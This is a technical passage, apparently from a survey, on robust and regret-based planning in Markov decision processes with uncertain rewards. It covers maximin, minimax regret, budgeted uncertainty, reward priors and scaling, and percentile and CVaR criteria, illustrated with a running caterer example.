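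If rewards and transitions are both unknown, even evaluating a single policy can be NP-hard. Grand-Clément proves this for sets that are rectangular polytopes and credits ChatGPT with finding the proof. The planner in the proof has only one action, so all the difficulty comes from the adversary's choices.

The construction starts from a network of people, some of whom know each other. From an initial state, the process moves to person j with probability x(j), which the adversary chooses. The reward for reaching j is minus the total probability of the people j knows, so the expected reward is minus the probability that two people drawn independently from x know each other. By a theorem of Motzkin and Straus, the adversary minimizes this reward by spreading the probability evenly over the largest clique, meaning the largest group in which everyone knows everyone else. If the clique has k members,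 two draws give different people with probability 1 − 1/k, so the worst-case value is −(1 − 1/k). Anyone who could compute this value efficiently could also find k, and finding the size of the largest clique is NP-hard.

The construction works only because the reward depends on the next state, which makes the expected immediate reward a product of two unknowns. If rewards depend only on the state and action, and the set is convex, compact and rectangular, evaluating a policy and finding the best one both become tractable again. Most papers on the joint problem make this assumption, according to Grand-Clément, although it rules out some problems.

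### Robustness as a penalty on the policy

Reinforcement-learning researchers often subtract a penalty from the objective when a policy concentrates its probability on few actions. They use this penalty, called regularisation, to encourage exploration and stabilise learning. *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization* (Derman, Geist and Mannor, 2021) proves that planning against an uncertain reward is equivalent to planning with such a penalty.

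Suppose the true reward is an estimate r₀ plus an error δ, and the errors in each state lie in a known set that does not depend on the other states. In a given state, a policy's expected immediate reward is

Σ π(a) · r₀(a) + Σ π(a) · δ(a), summed over actions a.

The adversary controls only the second sum. The lowest value of that sum depends on the policy and on the set of errors, but not on r₀. The planner can therefore forget about the adversary, plan with r₀, and subtract the penalty

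Ω(π) = the maximum over errors δ of −Σ π(a) · δ(a)

at each visit to the state.

If the set is a Euclidean ball, the squared errors in a state add up to at most α². The worst error vector points directly opposite the policy's vector of action probabilities, so δ(a) = −α · π(a)/‖π‖, where ‖π‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities. The second sum then equals −α‖π‖, so the penalty is α‖π‖. This is α for a deterministic policy, which has ‖π‖ = 1, and α/√n for a policy that chooses evenly among n actions.

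For example, suppose a planner makes a single decision between two actions with estimated rewards of 1 and 0.8, and α = 0.5. Always taking the first action guarantees a reward of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. An even mixture has an estimated reward of 0.9 and a penalty of about 0.35, so it guarantees about 0.55. The best policy takes the first action with probability 0.65 and guarantees about 0.56. This probability rises as α shrinks, and the planner always takes the first action once α is 0.2 or less.

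The penalty can greatly reduce computation time. On a grid of 25 squares, Derman and colleagues took 54.8 seconds to evaluate a policy by solving the adversary's problem at every step, and 0.02 seconds to evaluate the same policy using the penalty. The two methods gave the same values. The transitions in this test were also uncertain, so the penalty had an additional term that depended on the values of the states.

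One common penalty is the negative of the policy's entropy. Entropy, Σ π(a) · ln(1/π(a)), is high when the policy spreads its probability over many actions. Derman and colleagues match this penalty with a set in which the error for each action can be any number from ln(1/π(a)) upwards. The adversary picks the lowest permitted error for every action, and the average of these errors under the policy is the entropy. An action with probability 0.5 has a minimum error of 0.69, and one with probability 0.1 has a minimum error of 2.30. The set therefore depends on the policy and, unlike Θ, is not a fixed list of hypotheses about the reward. Derman and colleagues explain in the extended version that this is because standard penalties apply to a whole policy and not to separate state-action pairs.

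A fixed set can produce the same penalty if the errors for different actions constrain one another. One such set contains all errors for which the sum of e^(−δ(a)) over the actions is at most 1. The lowest average error under π is again the entropy, which the adversary attains with δ(a) = ln(1/π(a)). Raising the limit from 1 to the number of actions brings an error of zero into the set and lowers every policy's value by the same amount, so the ranking doesn't change. Entropy penalties therefore protect against a fixed set of rewards, but anyone using them would still have to check whether that set describes the errors they want to guard against.

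### Budgets for the adversary

Critics object that maximin planning prepares for disasters that almost never happen. A rectangular set lets the adversary choose the worst reward in every state at once. Gadot and colleagues warn that a self-driving car planning this way might never approach its destination.

They compare rectangular sets with a single ball around the whole reward function, where a larger error in one state limits the errors possible in other states. For a Euclidean ball, the penalty is α times the square root of the sum of the squared visitation frequencies. The adversary lowers the reward most where the policy goes most often, so the planner benefits from spreading its visits over states as well as actions. Suppose a deterministic policy divides a total frequency of 10 evenly among 100 states. Its penalty under the single ball is α. The smallest rectangular set containing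 this ball has a ball of radius α in every state, which raises the penalty to 10α. Applying a worst-case version of the Bellman equation to the single ball solves the problem for the larger rectangular set instead, so the answer is overly cautious.

A rectangular set does not always make the planner more cautious. If every reward may be wrong by up to α, independently of the others, the adversary lowers all of them by α. This reduces every policy's value by α/(1 − γ), so the planner chooses the same policy as it would using the estimated rewards.

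Mannor and colleagues instead limit the number of states in which the adversary can act. Each state has an estimated reward and a set of alternatives, and the adversary may deviate from the estimates in at most D states. If D = 0, the planner treats the estimates as exact, and if D equals the number of states, the set is rectangular again.

They also show how to choose D. If the states deviate independently and the expected number of deviations is m, then with probability at least 1 − δ the actual number is at most

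m + (L/3) · (1 + √(1 + 18m/L)), where L = ln(1/δ).

For 100 states that each deviate with probability 0.02, m is 2. With δ = 0.05 the bound is about 6.6, so protecting against six deviations is enough with at least 95 per cent probability. This is far less cautious than protecting against deviations in all 100 states. But the calculation requires the probability of a deviation and assumes that deviations are independent, so it brings back part of the prior that maximin planning is meant to avoid. Independence is doubtful if the errors have a common cause, such as a misunderstanding of what the user wants.

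If only the rewards are uncertain, a planner can find the best randomised policy for a given D in polynomial time, provided that a linear function is easy to minimise over each state's set. If the transitions are uncertain too, the problem is NP-hard. Mannor and colleagues avoid this difficulty in a second model, where the planner sees each deviation after it happens and can count how many the adversary has left. This model suits a helicopter pilot who can see a storm, but not a planner with a fixed, hidden θ.

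The need to randomise is a practical drawback. Grand-Clément points out that it would be hard to explain to doctors why a random-number generator is choosing their patients' treatments. In *Robust Deterministic Policies for Markov Decision Processes under Budgeted Uncertainty* (2024), Wu, Demeulemeester and Matuschke therefore looked for the best deterministic policy that depends only on the current state. They proved that finding it is NP-hard even if the process has two stages and only one reward can deviate.

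Their proof can be understood as a delivery problem. A depot receives one parcel of random type and sends it to one of n warehouses. The delivery earns 1, but an adversary may set the reward at one warehouse to 0, and the depot doesn't know which. A deterministic policy assigns each type to a warehouse, and the adversary chooses the warehouse most likely to receive the parcel. The policy can guarantee an expected reward of 1 − 1/n only if it divides the types into n groups with equal total probabilities, and deciding whether such a division exists is NP-hard in general. A randomised policy can always guarantee 1 − 1/n by choosing a warehouse uniformly at random.

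For the two-stage problem with one deviation, Wu and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that guarantees a deterministic policy with nearly a fifth of the best possible worst-case reward. For longer processes with more deviations, they prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee any fixed fraction of it, unless P = NP.

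## Limiting regret instead of maximising the worst case

A caterer who serves plain food every day guarantees a value of 40, but if the guest's taste is θ1, spicy food would have been worth 100. The maximin rule does not count this loss of 60. In their elicitation paper, first presented in 2009, Regan and Boutilier argue that a low value alone is not a fault, since some rewards are poor for every policy. A policy is at fault under a reward only if another policy would have done better under it.

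They therefore measure policies by regret, the value a policy loses compared with the best policy for the true reward. The criterion goes back to Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), although Regan and Boutilier note that Savage suggested it without endorsing it.

### Regret, maximum regret and minimax regret

Let V*_r be the highest value that any policy attains under reward r. The definition has three stages:

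Regret(π, r) = V*_r − V_r(π),

MR(π) = the maximum of Regret(π, r) over rewards r in R,

MMR = the minimum of MR(π) over policies π.

MR(π) is the maximum regret of a policy π, and a policy that attains MMR is a minimax-regret policy. If its maximum regret is δ, no other policy can outperform it by more than δ, whichever reward in R is true.

For the caterer, the best dish earns 10 a day under θ1 and 6 a day under θ2. A dish's daily regret in each case is how much less it earns than the best dish.

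| Dish | Regret under θ1 | Regret under θ2 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spicy | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Mild | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Plain | 6 | 2 | 6 |

No single dish has a largest daily regret below 6, but mixing dishes can lower it. If the caterer serves spicy food with probability x and plain food otherwise, the expected daily regret is 6(1 − x) under θ1 and 6x + 2(1 − x) = 2 + 4x under θ2. The first falls as x rises and the second grows, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, at x = 0.4. The expected regret is then 3.6 a day under either taste, or 36 in total.

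Adding mild food to the mixture cannot reduce the largest regret below 3.6. If θ1 has a weight of 0.4 and θ2 a weight of 0.6, the weighted regret is 3.6 for spicy food, 3.6 for plain and 4 for mild. Every mixture therefore has a weighted regret of at least 3.6, and its largest regret is at least as high as its weighted regret. A Bayesian caterer who gave θ1 a prior probability of 0.4 would also be indifferent between spicy and plain food. Like the maximin planner, the regret planner acts as if it had a prior that comes from the sizes of the rewards rather than from evidence.

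The three rules give three different menus. The figures are daily, and the Bayesian caterer considers the two tastes equally likely.

| Rule | Menu | Reward under θ1 | Reward under θ2 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean reward | Spicy every day | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Maximin | Plain every day | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Minimax regret | Spicy 40%, plain 60% | 6.4 | 2.4 | 3.6 |

The regret planner guarantees a reward of only 2.4 a day, whereas plain food guarantees 4. If the guest would cancel the contract at anything below 3, maximin would be the better rule, because a small loss against an ideal menu would not make up for losing the customer.

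In one respect, regret is easier to justify than maximin. When the guest with taste θ2 also enjoyed a view worth 10 a day, the maximin caterer switched to spicy food. The regret caterer keeps the same menu, because the view adds 10 to both the menu's reward and the best possible reward, leaving the difference unchanged. Comparing regrets still requires rewards under different tastes to be on a common scale. If every reward under θ2 were three times as large, the regrets under θ2 would be 18 for spicy food, 0 for mild and 6 for plain, and the regret caterer would do best to serve plain food every day.

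### Searching for the worst reward

For a finite Θ, minimax regret is hardly more difficult to compute than maximin. The planner solves one ordinary MDP for each parameter to find V*_θ, which is then a known constant, and solves the linear program

minimise δ,

subject to V*_θ − Σ f(s, a) · r_θ(s, a) ≤ δ for every θ in Θ,

with the usual flow equations on the frequencies f. For one of the small random MDPs of Chan and colleagues, the only extra work is to solve 64 ordinary MDPs first.

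The polytopes that Regan and Boutilier use are harder to search. A regret adversary maximises V*_r − V_r(π), and V*_r bends upwards wherever a different policy becomes the best. The maximum lies at a corner of the polytope, but there may be too many corners to check. If each of 50 state-action pairs has its own interval of possible rewards, the polytope has 2⁵⁰ corners, or about 10¹⁵. Regan and Boutilier credit Huan Xu and Shie Mannor with a proof that the problem is NP-hard.

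Dynamic programming, which solves a problem one step at a time, would give the wrong answer because it would let the adversary choose a new reward at each step. Suppose the caterer alternates spicy and plain food. If the guest has taste θ1, the regret is 6 on plain days and 0 on spicy days. If the guest has taste θ2, it is 2 on plain days and 6 on spicy days. An adversary that could change the guest's taste each day could cause a regret of 6 every day, which is impossible when the guest's taste is fixed.

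Regan and Boutilier instead keep the reward fixed over time and add constraints gradually, a technique known as constraint generation. They alternate between two optimisation problems. The master problem is a linear program that finds the policy with the smallest maximum regret, δ, against a short list of rewards, each paired with its best policy. The subproblem searches all of R for the reward and rival policy that cause the most regret for the master problem's policy. If that regret is larger than δ, they add the new pair to the list and solve the master problem again. If it equals δ, no reward in R can cause more regret for that policy, and the procedure stops.

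The caterer's problem takes three rounds. Suppose the master starts with an empty list and picks spicy food, with δ = 0. The subproblem finds θ2, with mild food as the rival and a regret of 6. Once θ2 is on the list, the master switches to mild food, with δ = 0, and the subproblem returns θ1, with spicy food as the rival and a regret of 10. With both tastes on the list, the master finds the mixture of spicy and plain food, with δ = 3.6. The subproblem cannot find a regret above 3.6, so the search ends.

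The subproblem is the slow part. Its unknowns are the reward r, the rival's value V(s) in each state, the value Q(s, a) of taking action a in state s and following the rival's policy afterwards, and a switch I(s, a) that is 1 if the rival takes action a in state s and 0 if it does not. With α(s) for the probability of starting in s, and f for the master's policy, the problem is to

maximise Σ α(s) · V(s) − Σ f(s, a) · r(s, a),

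subject to

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′),

V(s) ≥ Q(s, a),

V(s) ≤ Q(s, a) + M · (1 − I(s, a)),

where r must lie in R, each state has exactly one switch set to 1, and M is a large constant. The adversary wants V(s) to be as high as possible, so something has to hold it down to a value that a real policy could achieve. The last inequality does this for the action whose switch is on. For the other actions, M makes the inequality too loose to matter. Because the switches must be whole numbers, this is a mixed-integer program, and with ten states and five actions it has 50 switches.

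On 20 random MDPs of that size, the gap between the master's value and the subproblem's value shrank very quickly in the early rounds. The true minimax regret always lies between the two values, so a planner can stop early and know how far from optimal its policy might be. But computing time grew faster than linearly with the number of states, and Regan and Boutilier considered the exact method feasible only for small MDPs.

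Letting the switches take fractional values turns the subproblem into a linear program. The reward this program finds still belongs to R but may not be the worst one, so the method can underestimate regret. The average error in minimax regret was well under 10 per cent. With this shortcut, each computation took less than three seconds on a problem with 90 states and 10 actions, in which computing resources were assigned to two servers.

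### Nondominated policies

The rival in the subproblem is always a nondominated policy, meaning one that is optimal for some reward in R. If R contains every blend of the caterer's two rewards, all three dishes are nondominated, since each is the best for some q. A fourth dish worth 3 a day under both tastes would be dominated, because plain food is always better.

*Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies* (Regan and Boutilier, 2010) uses this fact to remove the switches. Once the rival g is fixed, its advantage over the master's policy f is Σ (g(s, a) − f(s, a)) · r(s, a). This is linear in r, so a small linear program can find the reward that maximises it. The planner solves one such program for each nondominated policy and adds the result with the largest advantage to the master's list. On random MDPs with up to seven states, this took roughly a tenth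 as long as the mixed-integer method.

The planner must first find the nondominated policies. Regan and Boutilier's πWitness algorithm does this, starting with the optimal policy for an arbitrary reward. It then changes one action of a known policy and searches for a reward under which the changed policy would beat every policy found so far. If such a reward exists, the algorithm solves the MDP for it and adds the optimal policy to the collection. The collection is complete when no single change to any known policy leads to such a reward.

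The number of nondominated policies is the main obstacle. It depends much more on how many separate numbers define the reward than on the size of the MDP. When the reward depended on two yes-or-no features of the state, going from 4 to 64 states raised the average number only from about 3 to about 11. Adding features to the reward in MDPs with 64 states had a far larger effect:

| Reward dimensions | Average number of nondominated policies | Average time for πWitness |
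|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 second |
| 4 | 10 | 5 seconds |
| 6 | 760 | 20 minutes |
| 8 | 6,116 | 22 hours |

A planner can work with only some of these policies. Let ε be the largest amount, over all rewards in R, by which the best policy in this subset falls short of the true optimum. Regan and Boutilier prove that the computed minimax regret is then too low by at most ε, and that the resulting policy's maximum regret exceeds the true minimum by at most 2ε. The second bound can be tightened to ε, because restoring the missing policies raises any policy's maximum regret by at most ε, and the computed minimax regret is no higher than the true one.

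In MDPs with 256 states and six reward dimensions, 500 policies were enough to bring the error in minimax regret below 2 per cent. Finding these policies took just under two hours on average, but a planner has to do this only once. Computing minimax regret with them then took less than 0.4 seconds.

πWitness does not reveal ε as it runs, so a user who stops it early has no guarantee. In their 2011 paper, Regan and Boutilier solve this problem with an algorithm that divides R into regions, one for each known policy, according to which of them is best. Within a region, the known policy's value is linear in the reward and the optimal value is convex, so the error is largest at a corner. The algorithm computes the error at the corners and adds the optimal policy for the worst of them. In tests with 128 states, ε fell below 1 per cent of its initial value after 500 policies and to nearly 0.1 per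 cent after 2,000.

They also applied it to a system with 12 reward dimensions that prompts people with dementia through tasks such as washing their hands. A one-second calculation could include fewer than 5 per cent of the nondominated policies. But as a caregiver's answers narrow down R, some policies stop being optimal for any remaining reward, and the planner can replace them with more useful ones.

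In *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs*, Eunsoo Oh and Kee-Eung Kim speed up the search by dividing R into regions, each with its own optimal policy. The algorithm starts in one region, works out its borders and crosses each of them to find the neighbouring policies. Its running time grows in proportion to the number of nondominated policies, whereas each linear program in πWitness grows with the collection. An approximate version follows random straight lines through R. On MDPs with 64 states, four reward dimensions and about 10,700 nondominated policies, it came within 1 per cent of the true minimax regret in 33 seconds, which πWitness failed to do in 20 minutes.

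These advances weaken the objection that minimax regret takes too much computation, but the number of nondominated policies can still grow exponentially with the number of states. Regan and Boutilier claim that minimax-regret decisions are often easier to compute than decisions that maximise expected value under a prior. This is not true when the Bayesian planner needs only the mean reward, because it then solves just one ordinary MDP.

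### Dependence on the menu

An older objection from decision theory is that regret depends on which alternatives are available, including ones the planner would never choose. The minimax-regret caterer never serves mild food. But if mild food is taken off the menu, plain food becomes the best dish under θ2, and the regret of serving spicy food to that guest falls from 6 to 4. The maximum regret is now lowest when 6(1 − x) = 4x, so the caterer serves spicy food 60 per cent of the time instead of 40. Neither a Bayesian caterer with q = 0.5 nor a maximin caterer would change what they serve.

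Regan and Boutilier's result on nondominated policies is a partial reply. If R is convex, adding a policy that is not optimal for any reward in R changes neither the standard of comparison nor the planner's best choice, so nobody can manipulate the planner by adding plainly inferior options. Mild food matters because it is the best dish for one of the guests. A defender of regret can say that it should matter, because failing to serve mild food is a real loss only when the caterer could have served it.

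This reply is convincing if the planner will be judged against what was possible, but less so if the list of actions depends partly on arbitrary modelling choices. Leaving out an impractical action may change the recommended policy, even though nobody would have used that action. Anyone who plans by regret therefore has to choose the actions in the model as carefully as the rewards.

### Regret with uncertain transitions

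Stage-by-stage methods become even more attractive when the transitions are also unknown, because the linear program no longer works. Ahmed, Varakantham and colleagues (2013), in *Regret based Robust Solutions for Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*, draw a sample of complete MDPs, each with its own rewards and transitions, and look for the policy with the smallest maximum regret over the sample. The policy's value now contains products of two unknowns, the probability of an action and the value of what follows. They rewrite each product as a difference of two squares,

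π · v = ((v + π)/2)² − ((v − π)/2)²,

and approximate the squares with short straight lines, which gives a mixed-integer program. To keep the sample small, they choose MDPs whose optimal policies differ as much as possible. In a rescue problem on a grid of 16 squares, a policy computed from 25 MDPs had a regret within 10 per cent of its regret on a test set of 250.

This method was too slow for a larger stock-control problem with 20 time steps, so Ahmed and colleagues introduced a short-sighted form of regret. It adds up, over all steps, the difference between the best immediate reward available in the current state and the reward of the chosen action. If the uncertainty at each step is independent of the uncertainty at other steps, dynamic programming can minimise this total, and it solved the stock-control problem within a minute.

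The short-sighted measure can be far from true regret. Suppose a shopkeeper has a single painting that would sell for 10, and keeps it for five days. The true regret is 10, but the short-sighted measure is 50 because it counts a loss of 10 on each day. The 2013 paper states that the measure never exceeds true regret, which this example contradicts. *Sampling Based Approaches for Minimizing Regret in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes (MDPs)* (Ahmed, Varakantham and colleagues, 2017) corrects the error and adds another substitute, one-step regret, which is used to look for a policy that no change at a single time step can improve. On both of the paper's test problems, policies that minimised the substitutes had lower true regret than policies from the direct method. This was possible only because the direct method is approximate, since no policy can have lower true regret than one that minimises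 it exactly.

### Preparing several policies

Sometimes a planner will learn the true model just before acting, but too late to design a new policy for it. A rescue team, for instance, may have to train for a few standard plans and choose between them on arrival. In *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies*, Lutz, Vos and colleagues (2026) look for the best set of k policies for such cases. A set's regret under a given model is the regret of its best member, and they aim to minimise the largest such regret across the possible models. A caterer who will learn the guest's taste at the door needs only two menus, one all spicy and one all mild, to reduce regret to zero.

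Lutz and colleagues consider deterministic policies that depend only on the current state, and prove that the problem is NP-hard even for k = 1. Their proof uses models with different transitions, but uncertain rewards are enough to make the problem hard. In the delivery problem from the discussion of maximin, suppose there are two warehouses and one of them gives no reward. The regret is the share of parcels that goes to that warehouse. A deterministic policy can limit it to a half only if it splits the parcel types into two groups of equal probability, and deciding whether such a split exists is the same NP-hard question as before.

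Their algorithm, KAPS, searches over ways of dividing the models into k groups and over policies for each group, discarding any branch that cannot beat the best solution so far. With one policy and a five-minute limit, it found the lowest regret on 11 of 13 test problems and came within 0.01 of the lowest on the other two. It proved its answer optimal on nine problems, compared with three for the mixed-integer method of Ahmed and colleagues. On every type of problem, adding a second policy reduced regret more than adding any later one, and on two types it eliminated regret. One set of tests, on machine maintenance, had uncertain costs but known transitions, making it strictly an uncertain-reward problem. On these tests, KAPS found provably optimal pairs of policies within about 100 seconds, even with 100 possible models or about 500 states.

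*Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Engelen, Junges and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the rewards are known and the transitions are not. The planner starts without knowing the true model and picks from a prepared portfolio of policies as evidence accumulates. In the introductory example, a device has an unknown slip p between 0 and 1, and a calibration c succeeds with probability 1 − (p − c)². The best single setting, c = 1/2, has a maximum regret of 1/4. A portfolio of 0, 1/2 and 1 reduces this to 1/16, and five evenly spaced settings reduce it to 1/64.

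In a simulation of climate control in a data centre, the largest regret over 1,000 sampled environments fell from 14.28 with one policy to 3.86 with two and 0.80 with ten. The single policy came from a clustering procedure that did not minimise its regret directly, so part of the first drop may be due to a poor choice of that policy. These figures also assume that the planner always picks the best policy in its portfolio. When it had to try the policies and observe their returns instead, it had identified the best of ten in only about half of the runs after 10,000 trials. The policy it recommended was still almost as good.

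A portfolio of this kind would not help the caterer who never finds out whether the guest enjoyed the meal. When only the reward is uncertain, the transitions are the same under every θ, so observing them gives no evidence about which policy to use. A second policy becomes useful only once the planner observes rewards or learns about θ from some other source.

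## How far the prior can be trusted

A Bayesian caterer serves plain food if q is 0.35 and spicy food if it is 0.45, so an error of 0.1 in the prior can change every meal. The case for averaging therefore depends on where the prior comes from. Maximin and minimax regret don't use q, but they still require comparing rewards under one taste with rewards under another, and this comparison can be as doubtful as the prior.

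### Where priors over rewards come from

Experts can often bound a reward more easily than they can say how likely each value is. Suppose a chef says that spicy food is worth between 0 and 10 a day to a new guest, for whom plain food is worth 4. If the caterer treats every value as equally likely, the mean is 5 and spicy food is the better choice. But the caterer could instead describe the guest by a tolerance for heat h between 0 and 1, with a reward of 10h², and treat every h as equally likely. The mean is then 3.3 and plain food is the better choice, although the chef's bounds are the same. Experts may also disagree, and *Solving Uncertain MDPs with Objectives that are Separable over Instantiations* (Adulyasak, Varakantham and colleagues) lists such conflicts among the reasons why models are hard to specify exactly.

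Frequencies from records of earlier guests mislead if the new guest comes from a different population. Ruan, Chen and Ho (2023), in *Risk-Averse MDPs under Reward Ambiguity*, also warn that estimates from small samples tend to be too optimistic. Even if the estimate for each policy is right on average, the planner picks the policy with the highest estimate, and that estimate is probably high partly by luck.

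Demonstrations are evidence about one particular user. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, note that infinitely many reward functions usually fit a set of demonstrations, so the observer's initial prior still affects the result. So does the observer's assumption about how often the demonstrator makes mistakes. In one of their tests, a cautious policy departed from the demonstration in one state when the model allowed for occasional errors, but matched every demonstrated action when the model allowed for hardly any.

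A designer's rough specification is another kind of evidence. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) treats a hand-written reward as a proxy, which the designer probably chose because it led to good behaviour in a training environment. If the true reward is r, the probability that the designer chooses proxy w is proportional to

exp(β · V_r(w)),

where V_r(w) is the true value of the behaviour that w produces in that environment. The constant β, which *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) calls the designer's rationality, measures how reliably the designer picks good proxies. Bayes' rule then converts the chosen proxy into a distribution over true rewards.

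Suppose the caterer's manager considered two instructions, "serve spicy" and "serve plain", and chose the first. Serving spicy is worth 10 a day under θ1 and 0 under θ2, while serving plain is worth 4 under both. If θ1 and θ2 were equally likely beforehand, the choice raises the probability of θ1 to 0.89 with β = 0.5, but only to 0.62 with β = 0.1. This single choice does not show which β is right. It is also evidence only about the dishes on the menu at the time, not about others such as fish.

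*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) combines proxies that a designer writes separately for several environments, and assumes that the proxies are independent given the true reward. Under that assumption, with β = 0.5, a second instruction to serve spicy food would raise the probability of θ1 from 0.89 to 0.98. But if the manager was only repeating an earlier misjudgement, the probability should have stayed at 0.89.

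### Rewards on different scales

Even a planner with a perfect estimate of q needs the rewards on a common scale. At q = 0.1, the daily means are 1 for spicy food, 5.4 for mild and 4 for plain, so the uninformed caterer serves mild food. Multiplying θ1's payoffs by ten changes the means to 10, 5.4 and 7.6, and the caterer switches to spicy food.

For a Bayesian planner, multiplying r_θ by a constant c has the same effect as multiplying the prior weight p(θ) by c and rescaling the weights to add up to 1. In the example, the weight on θ1 rises from 0.1 to 1/(1 + 0.9), or about 0.53. The planner therefore cannot set the prior before fixing the units of the rewards. Observed choices do not determine these units in the exponential model above, because multiplying the reward by ten and dividing β by ten leaves the predicted behaviour unchanged.

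The change also affects the maximin and minimax-regret menus:

| Rule | Original payoffs | θ1's payoffs multiplied by ten |
|---|---|---|
| Mean reward, q = 0.1 | Mild every day | Spicy every day |
| Maximin | Plain every day | Mild 86%, plain 14% |
| Minimax regret | Spicy 40%, plain 60% | Spicy 91%, plain 9% |

The maximin caterer moves towards mild food because a little plain food now earns enough from a guest with taste θ1, so the caterer can concentrate on θ2. The regret caterer moves away from mild food because serving the wrong dish under θ1 now loses up to 100 a day.

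### Normalising the rewards

One remedy is to rescale the rewards so that the worst policy under each parameter scores 0 and the best scores 1. Plain food then scores 0.4 under θ1 and 0.67 under θ2, whatever the original units. But this assumes that the stakes are equally high under every parameter, even if a guest with one taste would barely notice the food and a guest with the other would fall ill.

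The range also depends on policies that nobody would choose. At q = 0.5, plain food has the highest average score, 0.53. Adding a dish worth −90 under θ1 and 0 under θ2 changes the θ1 scores of spicy, mild and plain food to 1, 0.9 and 0.94. Mild food then has the highest average, 0.95.

Adulyasak and colleagues measure a policy against the best value for each reward instead. They look for the policy with the highest probability of reaching a target share b of that value:

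maximise Pr(V_θ(π) ≥ b · V*_θ).

Multiplying the rewards under one parameter scales both sides of the inequality by the same factor. With a target of 50 per cent, a caterer who serves spicy food a fifth of the time and plain food otherwise meets the target under both tastes, earning 5.2 out of 10 under θ1 and 3.2 out of 6 under θ2. But the criterion depends on the zero point. If a guest with taste θ2 also enjoys a view worth 10 a day, even spicy food earns 10 out of 16, so the caterer can serve it every day and still meet the target. A share of the best value is also meaningless if that value is negative, as it is when all the rewards are negative.

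Subtracting the value of a reference policy removes the dependence on the zero point. Brown and colleagues use the demonstrator's policy as the reference, and *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) mentions a similar comparison with the reward of some baseline features. The units remain a problem, because multiplying the rewards by ten also multiplies the differences by ten. To set the units, a planner needs information from outside the model, such as how much a guest would pay to swap one dish for another. Money is a reasonable common unit for two hypotheses about one guest, but it works less well for two guests, because a rich guest may pay more for a smaller pleasure.

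### Guarantees with a chosen probability

A planner who roughly trusts the prior but fears bad outcomes can keep the prior and maximise something other than the mean. Delage and Mannor (2010), in *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty*, study percentile criteria, which maximise the value that a policy reaches with a given probability:

maximise y, subject to Pr(V_θ(π) ≥ y) ≥ 1 − ε.

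The probability is over θ alone, because V_θ(π) already averages over chance events. *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* (2019) notes that y is useful in practice because it is a lower bound on performance that holds with high confidence. Financial analysts call this quantity value at risk.

Suppose q = 0.9. Spicy food earns 10 a day under θ1, so the caterer can guarantee 10 with 80 per cent probability, compared with 4 for plain food and nothing for mild food. At the 95 per cent level, the caterer must also account for θ2, so the guarantee for spicy food falls to 0 and plain food is best with 4. Mixing dishes does not improve either result. Up to the 90 per cent level, the caterer plans as if θ1 were certain, and above it the caterer follows the maximin rule. The choice of β in the manager's example now matters, because a probability of 0.89 for θ1 is enough to choose spicy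 food at the 80 per cent level, but 0.62 is not.

With many parameters, the planner must choose which to disregard. If the 64 parameters of Chan and colleagues were equally likely, a planner giving a 90 per cent guarantee could disregard any six, which can be chosen in about 75 million ways. The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) credits Delage and Mannor with proving that the general problem is NP-hard.

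The problem is tractable if the rewards have a joint normal distribution with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. A policy's value is a weighted sum of rewards, so it is normally distributed too, and the level it exceeds with probability 1 − ε is its mean minus a multiple of its standard deviation. The planner's problem is to

maximise μ · f − z‖Σ^(1/2) f‖,

where f is the list of visitation frequencies and z is about 1.645 for a 95 per cent guarantee. If ε is below 0.5, this is a second-order cone program, a kind of convex problem that standard solvers handle efficiently.

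For example, suppose a caterer expects a new curry to be worth 10 a day, with a standard deviation of 4, and a new soup to be worth 8, with a standard deviation of 1. The errors in the two estimates are independent. With 95 per cent probability, the curry is worth at least 3.4 and the soup at least 6.4. Serving curry 13 per cent of the time and soup otherwise raises this 95 per cent guarantee to 6.6, because both dishes are unlikely to fall well below their expected values.

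The percentile does not depend on how bad the disregarded cases are. If spicy food made a guest with taste θ2 ill, lowering the reward by 1,000, the caterer with q = 0.9 could still guarantee a reward of 10 with 80 per cent probability.

### Averaging over the worst cases

Brown and colleagues therefore use conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over the worst outcomes with total probability 1 − α. With q = 0.9 and α = 0.8, half of the worst 20 per cent of cases for spicy food involve taste θ2. The average over that 20 per cent is 5, which still beats plain food's 4. If spicy food made the θ2 guest ill, the average would be −495. With the original payoffs, the caterer switches to plain food once 1 − α is smaller than a sixth.

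Their formula for CVaR also works for a finite list of rewards:

CVaR = max over σ of { σ − E[max(0, σ − V_θ(π))] / (1 − α) }.

For spicy food, the best σ is 10, which gives 10 − (0.1 × 10)/0.2 = 5. A planner can choose σ and the policy together in one linear program, so it can solve the problem in polynomial time. The full method, BROIL, maximises λ times the mean plus (1 − λ) times the CVaR. It solved problems with thousands of states in a few hundred seconds on a laptop.

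Brown and colleagues tested BROIL on a machine that passes through four stages of wear. Replacing parts had a normally distributed cost. Doing nothing had a low average cost but a small chance of a very high one, especially in an old machine. They drew 2,000 reward functions and set α = 0.99. With λ = 1, the policy never replaced a part. With λ = 0, it sometimes did so in the second and third stages and always did in the fourth. Intermediate values of λ slightly lowered the expected return but greatly improved returns in the tail.

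In another test, a robot saw a demonstration that stayed on white squares and had to decide whether to take a shortcut through red ones. The mean-reward policy took the shortcut. The policy that maximised only CVaR also crossed a red square, because white squares might be bad too and the longer route had more of them. When Brown and colleagues measured value relative to the demonstrator, the most cautious policy avoided red squares. The demonstrator had never entered one, so if red squares were very bad, crossing one would have put the robot far behind. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) explains that with this baseline the robot can still outperform the demonstrator where it is confident about the reward, and stay close to the demonstration where it is not.

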